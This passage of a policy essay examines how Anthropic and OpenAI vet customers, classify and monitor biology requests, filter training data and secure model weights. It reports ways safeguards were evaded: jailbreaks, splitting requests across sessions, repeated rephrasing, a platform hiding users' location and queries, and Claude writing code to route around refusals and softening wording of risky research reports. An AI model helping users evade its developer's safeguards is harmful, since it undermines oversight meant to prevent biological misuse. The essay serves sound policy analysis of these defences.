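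Anthropic publishes much more about how it vets customers in cybersecurity than in biology. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses can apply for Red Team Access, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A small testing firm, for example, must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two people with recognised qualifications, and Anthropic prefers documents that it can check independently. A biology programme could ask for biosafety approvals and trial registrations in the same way. But it could not ask for an equivalent of the permission a security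 tester gets from a computer system's owner, because nobody owns a virus or can consent on behalf of everyone it might infect.

### Matching access to the risk

Carter and Butchello (January 2026) proposed a managed access framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework ties access to a tool's risk level, so a developer could leave a low-risk tool open to everyone and reserve strict vetting for tools that might contribute to a catastrophe. Most scientists would then never have to apply for access, and reviewers could spend their time on requests for the riskier tools.

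Both companies follow this principle to some extent. OpenAI requires a further review before a Discovery customer can use the Research models, and Anthropic distinguishes Standard from High-risk grants. But the principle is easier to apply to a biological design tool, which does one kind of task, than to a general model. Anthropic's public and restricted models are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's Discovery tier puts tighter controls on a version of Rosalind that Research customers can also choose. The risk here depends on both the model and its active safeguards, so a single rating for the model would not be enough to decide who should have access.

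OpenAI also monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, even though Research customers could do more harm. There is a practical argument for this, since a laboratory doing advanced virology would probably set off a sensitive monitor all the time, and its staff would learn to ignore the warnings. But it means that OpenAI relies most heavily on its entry checks for the riskiest customers.

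A company that uses risk levels also has to decide who sets them. OpenAI rates its own models. RAND's index of biological design tools is more independent, but its ratings leave out the tools' names, so a developer cannot base access rules on them. A tool's risk may also depend on what people combine it with. OpenAI offers everyone a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, so a researcher who is denied access to GPT-Rosalind can still do a lot without it. This makes a wrong refusal less harmful, but it also limits how much protection the vetting provides.

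### An insider at a trusted institution

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish for certain where the anthrax had come from.

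If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed every organisational check that OpenAI describes. The laboratory was genuine, its mission was defensive, and Ivins had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. An expert panel later examined his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. If an army laboratory could miss or disregard such signs in someone who had worked there for decades, an AI company is unlikely to spot them in an application form.

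The case is weaker evidence about what an AI model would add. Ivins already had the expertise and the bacteria, so a model might not have helped him much. A more worrying insider today might be someone who has access to a laboratory but lacks the specialist knowledge to misuse it, such as a technician or a biologist from another field. GPT-Rosalind could supply some of that knowledge.

OpenAI addresses this by requiring customers to have controls against insider risk and to give staff no more access than they need. It also looks for activity that does not fit the customer's approved purpose. These measures could work well at a large drug company with a security department. At Larkfield, the head of research might choose the users, administer the account and be one of its heaviest users, so nobody independent would check that person's behaviour. Misuse that fits the approved purpose would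 be especially hard to catch, because it is normal for someone at a vaccine company to ask how a weakened virus might regain its strength.

The danger also grows with the number of users, even if the vetting stays equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in 100,000 would try to misuse the model. The chance that at least one user would try is about 1% among 1,000 users and about 39% among 50,000. Most people who tried would probably fail, but a company still cannot assume that a scheme that worked for a few dozen laboratories will be safe for thousands.

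### Who gets left out

Keeping the number of users small can also exclude legitimate researchers, especially those in small laboratories outside the US. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for laboratories at US universities. A university laboratory elsewhere needs to belong to an organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement and maintain the kind of security that large companies expect, with managed accounts, separate roles and administrators who control them. A four-person laboratory in a poor country may do careful and valuable work on a local disease without having any of this.

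Some of these requirements are relevant to safety. For example, a laboratory whose staff all share one password cannot tell who asked a dangerous question. But having an Enterprise agreement mainly shows that an organisation can afford one. It is weak evidence that the people there are competent, honest and reliable, the qualities Onora O'Neill thinks we should look for. Reviewers may also find it easier to approve a famous institution than an unfamiliar one with equally good safeguards, because they already know the famous one and can defend the decision if something goes wrong.

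In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which concerns a related scheme for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of difficulty for some researchers with beneficial aims. It defends this as a conservative approach that puts safety first in dual-use work. OpenAI now provides a managed workspace for GPT-Rosalind to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account, which should help smaller applicants. Rosalind Biodefense also covers the cost of access, but only for work on defences such as early detection and pandemic preparedness, so a laboratory studying a neglected parasite might not qualify.

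Anthropic has offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world, and grants of up to $50,000 in credits for individual projects. These reduce the cost of using its models but do not loosen the restrictions on biology. When Anthropic announced the places in August, it said that biologists and chemists would for now have to use its less capable Opus models. A physicist with a free place could therefore use the best public model for professional research, but a biologist could not. The difference in risk may justify this, but a free place is of limited use to a biologist who needs the stronger model.

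A country whose scientists cannot use the best models will find it harder to develop its own vaccines, and may have to wait for companies elsewhere to do it. If an outbreak starts there, the delay could affect everyone. Making small foreign laboratories easier to verify would be better than simply relaxing the rules, because an attacker could exploit relaxed rules by posing as one. For instance, a national academy or regional health agency that knows a laboratory well could vouch for it, and the AI company could provide the secure workspace.

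### Appeals and conflicts of interest

If OpenAI rejects Larkfield because a reviewer misunderstands its work, Larkfield can apply again, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice, and to contact support if the next step is unclear. Its published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is similar. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

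Companies have a good reason not to explain every refusal in detail, since an attacker who learned which document looked suspicious could submit a better forgery. They can keep their reasons confidential and still allow applicants an independent review. An outside panel could read the file, ask a virologist about the disputed project, and tell the company to reconsider without revealing how it detects fraud. The reviews would also give outsiders some evidence about the quality of the company's decisions, since frequent disagreement from the panel would be a sign that something was wrong.

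Appeals would not catch mistaken approvals, because successful applicants have no reason to complain and the people who might be harmed do not know about the mistake. To find these errors, someone would have to examine a sample of approved customers as well as rejected ones.

An AI company's commercial interests could favour either approving or refusing a customer. A large drug company may spend far more on the model than a university laboratory, which makes it a more attractive customer. OpenAI has a dedicated life sciences team and works with consultancies such as McKinsey to help organisations find uses for GPT-Rosalind. This is not improper, but it means OpenAI is trying to win the same customers it is supposed to vet. But if an attacker were found to have used a company's model, the damage to the company would greatly exceed the revenue from one account. Together, these incentives may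 make companies too generous to large, familiar customers and too strict with small, unknown ones.

A newer conflict arises when the seller does research itself. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes, some of which are for rare muscular dystrophies in children. An applicant to its verification programme could therefore be a competitor of Anthropic or one of its partners. Rejecting that applicant, or reviewing the application slowly, could give Anthropic's own project an advantage. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and its programmes are at an early stage. But a rejected competitor could not tell whether safety was the reason, and Anthropic would find it hard to prove that it was. The US government's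 involvement helps only when officials review the decision, and their main concern is likely to be national security rather than fair treatment of a rival drug company.

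## Blocking and detecting misuse

A vetted customer may still misuse a model, and most users of public models go through no vetting. Companies therefore also try to block dangerous answers and detect people who keep asking for them.

### What happens to a dangerous question

Suppose a virologist at Larkfield, the fictional vaccine company, asks Anthropic's public model Fable 5 which changes could make a weakened virus dangerous again. One defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding tricks, called jailbreaks, that get around this training.

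A classifier works independently of the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's classifiers also look for jailbreak attempts, and that any request they block goes to a weaker model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. That model was Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026 and Opus 5 by August. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback on any topic. Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens, which is fair to a virologist with a legitimate question but also shows an attacker which requests are blocked.

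An attacker can also split a project into pieces that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of abuse of its Claude models, describes an Iranian user who was building spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the user broke the work into small tasks across several sessions. To catch this, a company has to keep conversations for a while and look for patterns across days and accounts. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

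If someone at the company concludes that a user is misusing the model, the company usually bans the account, though the user can try to open another one.

### Fable 5's biology block

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In June, Anthropic said this was no longer enough, because it had become worried about well-resourced attackers doing risky research and because its newer models were better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of its outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. A filter for known weapons might miss a skilled researcher working on something new, so Anthropic widened the block to most of biology and chemistry. Constantin reports that harmless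 requests then set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Fable 5's biology classifier learns what to allow and what to block from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic rewrote these rules, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and used them to produce new training data. As a safety margin, the classifier still blocks some questions that resemble dangerous ones but are very likely harmless. But people can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and textbook biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving life sciences research and development still go to the Opus models.

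Anthropic described the 85% improvement in August as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September, when it released Fable 5.1, as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would be similar if nearly all the earlier fallbacks had been false alarms, which is plausible for such a broad filter.

The August announcement gives no comparable figure for dangerous requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The missing figure matters because a company can reduce false alarms either by making a classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones or by making it less sensitive. A classifier that ignored 85% of biology questions at random would also cut fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic's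 tests would presumably have caught anything that crude, but readers could not detect a smaller rise in missed requests.

Anthropic publishes more about its classifiers for hacking than about those for biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has sections on how well the hacking classifiers cover harmful requests and withstand attack, but no equivalent sections for biology. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the harmful questions its classifiers miss, since they would show attackers what to ask, but the overall miss rate would reveal much less.

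Even a published miss rate would need careful interpretation, because attackers can try repeatedly. If a classifier missed 1% of dangerous requests at random, someone who rephrased a question 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one version through. The classifier would also flag about 99 of those attempts, so blocking works much better when the company also monitors the account. Attackers may be able to automate the rephrasing. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers had, in one or two days, done at least as well as the best human entries in its bounty contests.

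A classifier also protects only the conversations it runs on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this gap in coverage lasted eleven months before the company disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. Anthropic was honest to disclose the gap, but the public had no way to discover it earlier.

### Monitoring GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI chose a different design for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with classifiers that raise alarms but do not block answers in real time. OpenAI combines the alarms with signs of trouble in an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It can ask the customer for an explanation or add monitoring before it restricts access. The process depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information OpenAI has, so OpenAI may see much less of some customers'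 work than of others'.

Each design suits its users. Fable 5 is open to the public, and Anthropic knows little about most of the people who use it. Few of them need help with professional virology, and those the classifier blocks by mistake still get an answer from a good model. Blocking a lot of biology therefore causes fairly little inconvenience. GPT-Rosalind's customers, however, pay for help with the questions such a classifier would block. OpenAI also knows who these customers are and has contracts with them, so it can demand explanations from them, which would be pointless with an anonymous account.

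Monitoring usually detects misuse only after the model has answered. It may deter a scientist with a career to lose, but it does little against someone who needs just one answer, or a government that doesn't mind losing an account.

OpenAI could combine the two designs by blocking a few kinds of request that no vaccine laboratory needs to make, such as how to release a pathogen in a public place, and monitoring everything else. A classifier would provide a second check when the model fails to refuse, and it would hinder legitimate customers very little. Anthropic's programme for vetted biologists is closer to this combined design, since it loosens the safeguards on biology without removing all of them.

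### A thousand false alarms

Monitoring is difficult mainly because misuse is so rare. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will probably catch the malicious one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in a thousand will therefore be malicious, even though the classifier seems very accurate.

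The consequences of an alarm depend on how the company responds. If it sends the request to a weaker model, about 1,000 people get a slightly worse answer, which is worth it to stop a possible attack. If it banned every flagged user, it would ban about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. So a company can reasonably block requests on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before it punishes anyone.

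A person usually has to gather that evidence. If the company handled ten million requests a day, the classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would find about ten real attempts a day. The reviewers would need to know enough biology to tell vaccine research from weapons research. After hundreds of harmless conversations in a row, they might also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

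A second automated check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about one false alarm for each real one. In practice, the two systems would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging research on a live vaccine. Real users are also less predictable than test data. When Anthropic tried out a classifier for nuclear weapons, it flagged some harmless conversations, and the company cited events in the Middle East as one example of the cause.

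Looking at whole accounts is more promising. A person planning an attack would probably ask many dangerous questions, while most innocent users would rarely or never set off an alarm. But a virologist might set off alarms every day. False alarms are concentrated among the scientists whose legitimate work most resembles misuse, who also have the most to lose if a stranger reads their conversations.

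### Confidential research

Larkfield's conversations might contain unpublished results, the design of a vaccine it has not yet patented, or information about patients in a trial. For reasons like these, many companies want zero data retention, meaning the AI developer doesn't keep their conversations. This protects their secrets but prevents the developer from noticing a pattern of misuse that builds up over several weeks.

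According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to use models subject to the 30-day rule. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and designed a system that can store the conversations in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, but it sends the alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

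This should work well for a large bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's password, because the bank has a security department and wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It works badly if the customer itself is the danger. At Larkfield, the alarm might go to the head of research, who could be the person misusing the model. If a whole institute were working on a weapon, it would merely learn from the alarm that someone had noticed. The announcement leaves open what Anthropic would do about a customer that ignored the alarms.

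Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Yet Anthropic argued in the same announcement that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The risk in biology is smaller than this suggests, because Fable's classifier still blocks professional research in real time. But in June Anthropic had said it required 30-day retention for all traffic, and within three months it was making exceptions for customers who objected.

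### Five cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published its report on misuse, which includes five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had shared evidence of this kind before. All the scientists appeared to be doing real research, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. None of them used Fable or Mythos.

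The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade immunity. The work could have helped with vaccines, but it was planned at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found an online platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised their location and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they asked.

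Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and told the affected AI developers and government authorities, but did not publicly name them. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set up the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented the task as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers or reports from the chikungunya project, whose wording made the work sound less dangerous.

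In the second case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models over several weeks. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical, but it also reported that the models helped design studies and interpret data. Its judgement therefore depends heavily on its tests of how capable those models are.

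In both cases, the scientists or their supplier switched to another model after being blocked. A block therefore reduces the danger only to the extent that the next available model is worse, and one company cannot control how careful its competitors are.

In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, Opus 5 answers instead, so the fallback can still provide a lot of help if Opus 5's own safeguards classify the request as harmless.

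The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes with mostly medical aims. One researcher asked Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in this kind of research, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

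Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it could see only part of the scientists' work. It does not know whether any of the research was for a weapon, and it has not said publicly what the authorities did with its information. It also does not know how many cases it missed. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

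### Detective and judge

In these cases, Anthropic wrote the rules, searched the conversations, decided what they meant and imposed the penalty. It had practical reasons for doing all of this itself. Nobody else could see the conversations, and waiting for a court would have given the users more time. Losing access to an AI model is also a much lighter penalty than a court could impose.

Anthropic did not have to decide what the scientists in the last two cases intended, which would have been the hardest judgment. It banned their accounts for using Claude from countries where it is not available, which is easy to establish. If a scientist in Boston had done the same work, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself was unacceptable. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) reports that the company could not tell whether the research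 was legitimate and chose to be cautious because missing a real threat could be so serious. That is a reasonable policy for closing an account, but it would be a poor basis for accusing someone of a crime.

This distinction is easily lost when people outside the company describe the findings. Two outside experts read the report before its publication, and one of them, the former US defence official Andrew Weber, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which Anthropic had not claimed. Weber may know things about foreign weapons programmes that the company doesn't, but reading a finished report doesn't verify the evidence behind it. The scientists cannot give their side publicly without identifying themselves, and Anthropic withheld their names partly because naming them could endanger them.

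Anthropic also had something to gain from the report. The Florida news station WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a week after recommending programmes for trusted users, Anthropic launched one of its own. But a report meant only as advertising would probably have left out the operator who returned within days, or the code Claude wrote to help the platform get round Anthropic's safeguards. These admissions make the rest more believable, though they don't show whether Anthropic chose representative cases.

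*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing calls for the US government to review new AI models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultations with the companies. Reviewing a model before its release would not show whether a company had judged a particular user correctly. To check that, someone with a security clearance and knowledge of virology would have to read the conversations behind the five cases, along with a random sample of those that Anthropic examined and dismissed. The random sample matters more because it would show how often the company dismisses conversations that an independent expert would take seriously.

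## Training data, model weights and the company's own use

Vetting, blocking and monitoring apply to people who use a model through the company's own service. They cannot change what the model learned in training, stop a thief who has copied its weights, or restrain the company's own staff if the company exempts them.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

A biological design tool learns patterns from its training data. If the data contain few viral proteins, the tool should be worse at predicting how a change to such a protein would affect a virus. A developer can therefore try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous data out. An attacker with a convincing story might get a harmful request past a classifier, but would still get little help from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. The drawback is that the model would also be of little use to a vaccine company such as Larkfield.

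EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, the version of its protein model ESM3 that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, led by the non-profit Arc Institute, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, which helps explain how researchers could use the model to design new viruses of this kind.

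Both exclusions weakened the models as intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) finds that this kind of exclusion is only moderately effective and not durable.

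The effect of excluding data from training should last longer if the developer keeps the weights, because outsiders then cannot freely retrain the model. But a company that sells access has less reason to exclude virology data, since some of its best customers, such as those who pay for GPT-Rosalind, want help with virology. General language models also learn biology from textbooks and scientific papers, and Anthropic's models did well at predicting the assembly of a viral shell without being explicitly trained to do so. To prevent such abilities, a developer might have to remove a lot of ordinary biology from the training data, which would make the model less useful for medicine.

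### The Biosecurity Data Levels

If each developer decides what to leave out of its training data, a careless one can include everything that others removed. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most dangerous data before any developer can obtain them. Their proposal, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering.

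| Level | What it holds | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
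| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

The names of the data levels resemble those of the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated, so level 4 data does not have to come from a level 4 laboratory.

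Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model gains abilities closely related to its training data. They also assume that functional data, which record what a virus does, matter most, because living things are so complicated that a genetic sequence alone should reveal little about how easily a virus spreads. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility, the data in level 1 are more dangerous than the ranking suggests, and the levels need revising.

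Larkfield's tests of whether its virus could regain strength would probably produce level 3 data. Under the proposal, Larkfield's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, using rules written by an independent Pathogen Data Board that Congress would create. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Larkfield could appeal to an independent body, whereas OpenAI's published rules include no such appeal if OpenAI rejects Larkfield's application for GPT-Rosalind.

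*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues against relying on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to oversee work that it also funds. The paper calls for rules that cover private companies too and leave little room for opinion. It criticises existing policies that require scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Its own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, but it acknowledges that the Board would have to replace this with something more objective, such as lists of viral families and quantities of data.

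For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in what the proposal calls trusted research environments. They would send a program to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside. England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records in this way, but such systems have not handled large AI training runs. Those runs would need expensive computers, so the proposal recommends that Congress fund a shared platform that small laboratories can afford.

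The scheme covers only newly created data. Scientists have shared viral sequences openly for decades, and nobody could recall all the copies, so restricting them now would mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Exempting existing data makes the scheme more practical, but a developer could still train a model on everything already public. The researchers would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives. Because data cross borders easily, the scheme would work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

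### Checking what a private model learned

If a company says it trained its private biology model without any level 3 or level 4 data, an outsider could start checking the claim by comparing the model's performance on viral proteins with its performance on other proteins. Very good results on viral proteins would cast doubt on the claim. Poor results would support it, but the company might have trained the model to do badly on the test. With a general language model, even good results are ambiguous, because the model might have produced the answers by inference from permitted material.

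The training records would be better evidence. Before training begins, the company could give an independent body a digital fingerprint of each data file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company could not then quietly rewrite its list of data. This would not prove that the list was complete, so an inspector might also choose a few stretches of training at random, repeat them with the listed data, and check whether the model changes as recorded. That would be expensive, and the company would have to give the inspector access to the model's weights.

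A recent dispute involving Anthropic shows how hard such questions are to settle from outside. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The team had shared unpublished information with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

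Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic's answer may well be true, but Mestre has no way to check it. The main thing at stake here is credit for a discovery, but if a company wrongly claimed to have excluded dangerous pathogen data, customers and regulators might treat its model as safe and apply weaker safeguards.

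### When someone else has the weights

Vetting, classifiers and monitoring all stop working once someone runs a copy of the weights on other computers. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection either because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, most safeguards become brittle once someone has the weights and the software to run them. Theft is also hard to notice, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

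Publishing the weights has the same effect, except that the developer chooses it. The news site Forkast contrasts Evo 2, which anyone can download, with Anthropic's restricted models. Open release lets a laboratory in Nairobi that cannot get access to Mythos use Evo 2 without asking anyone. It also lets independent scientists test the model and publish what they find, so outsiders get better evidence about an open model than about a private one. But if those scientists discover that the developer underestimated the danger, nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

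A developer that intends to publish a model therefore needs stronger evidence of its safety than one that can still withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues think that controls on functional data would make open release less worrying. These controls might then help small laboratories that rely on open tools, even though they would restrict some of the data those laboratories use.

### RAND's five security levels

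RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five levels of security, according to the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

1. An amateur.
2. A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities.
3. A criminal syndicate, or an insider.
4. A leading state's intelligence service conducting a routine operation.
5. The same kind of service when the theft is one of its top priorities.

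RAND considered attackers ranging from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a top-priority operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It expected the highest level of security to require years of further work and help from national security agencies.

The right level of security depends on who might want the model. A lone novice, whom OpenAI's High threshold is meant to address, probably could not steal it from a well-defended company. A state with a secret weapons programme might have the hackers and the motive, though it may gain less from the model than a novice would. A criminal group with no interest in biology might steal the model and sell a copy to anyone, including someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

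When Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company had begun limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time did not cover defence against states that specifically targeted the company, or against insiders with access to systems that handled the weights. Anthropic was open about these exclusions, but they include some of the people best able to take a copy. These statements also describe the company's security a year before it released Mythos 5, so they are poor evidence of how well it protects that model.

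Limiting the outward flow of data works because the largest models are huge. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief who could send out one megabyte per second without being noticed would need about 23 days to copy it. At the same speed, copying a protein model with three billion weights would take 100 minutes. Smaller biology companies therefore cannot rely on this defence as much, and their models may also fall below the computing thresholds in some AI laws.

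A small company may have only a few people working on security. Its customers may also ask to run the model on their own computers to keep unpublished research private. Each installation is another place the model could be stolen from, so the company has to trust its customers' security as well as its own.

Outsiders cannot judge any of this by using the model. A company's report that it has found no theft is weak evidence, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace. Common security certificates, such as ISO 27001, show that an auditor has examined how a company manages its security risks, but not that the company could stop an intelligence service from stealing the weights. A company could get better evidence by hiring specialists to try to steal a decoy file from the systems that hold the weights. It could then publish who did the test, which of RAND's categories of attacker they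 imitated and whether they succeeded, without revealing the details of any weakness.

### Anthropic's biology laboratory

A company's own scientists can use a new model while customers are still waiting for approval. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it said it expected to open enrolment for scientists in its biology access programme soon. Its own biology team was already using the earlier Mythos 5.

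Later that month, the public learned that this team had a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, when Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed its existence in an interview for Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had been running the laboratory since the spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces the research group as a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. The team could presumably train later models on its own experimental results, giving the company biological training data that nobody outside has seen.

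Anthropic says the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2 and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 allows work with some human pathogens, such as salmonella, so Anthropic's stated limit is stricter than level 2 requires. The company also says human scientists do all the laboratory work.

If these statements are accurate, an accident in the laboratory is unlikely to start an epidemic. Bot Mutiny found no report that the laboratory had caused harm or broken a rule. But the public has only Anthropic's description to rely on, and the company's post mentions no outside oversight, such as an external audit or an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews an organisation's experiments. Anthropic may have such a committee without mentioning it. NIH rules require one for many kinds of genetic engineering,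 and at least two of its members must come from outside the institution, but those rules apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants.

Biosafety levels also don't cover work that a model does on a computer. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team found the enzymes. The team asked Mythos 5 to look for new systems of a certain kind in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search produced 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent noticed a repeating pattern in DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

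This search was not obviously dangerous, and it was productive because the agents were free to follow an unexpected lead. That freedom would be more worrying in research on viruses that infect people. The final reports might leave out some of what the agents found or tried, so an outside reviewer would also need a sample of the logs.

Anthropic's promise that people do all the bench work may not last. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company will use robots controlled by Claude for some tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude might one day run laboratory equipment, "but we aren't doing that today". Anthropic is already developing a shared specification, described in its *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and machines that handle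 liquids. Anthropic and its partners still have to build safety evaluations for it. Anyone who relies on the current limits would need to know when they change, but Anthropic has already run a laboratory for months before telling the public.

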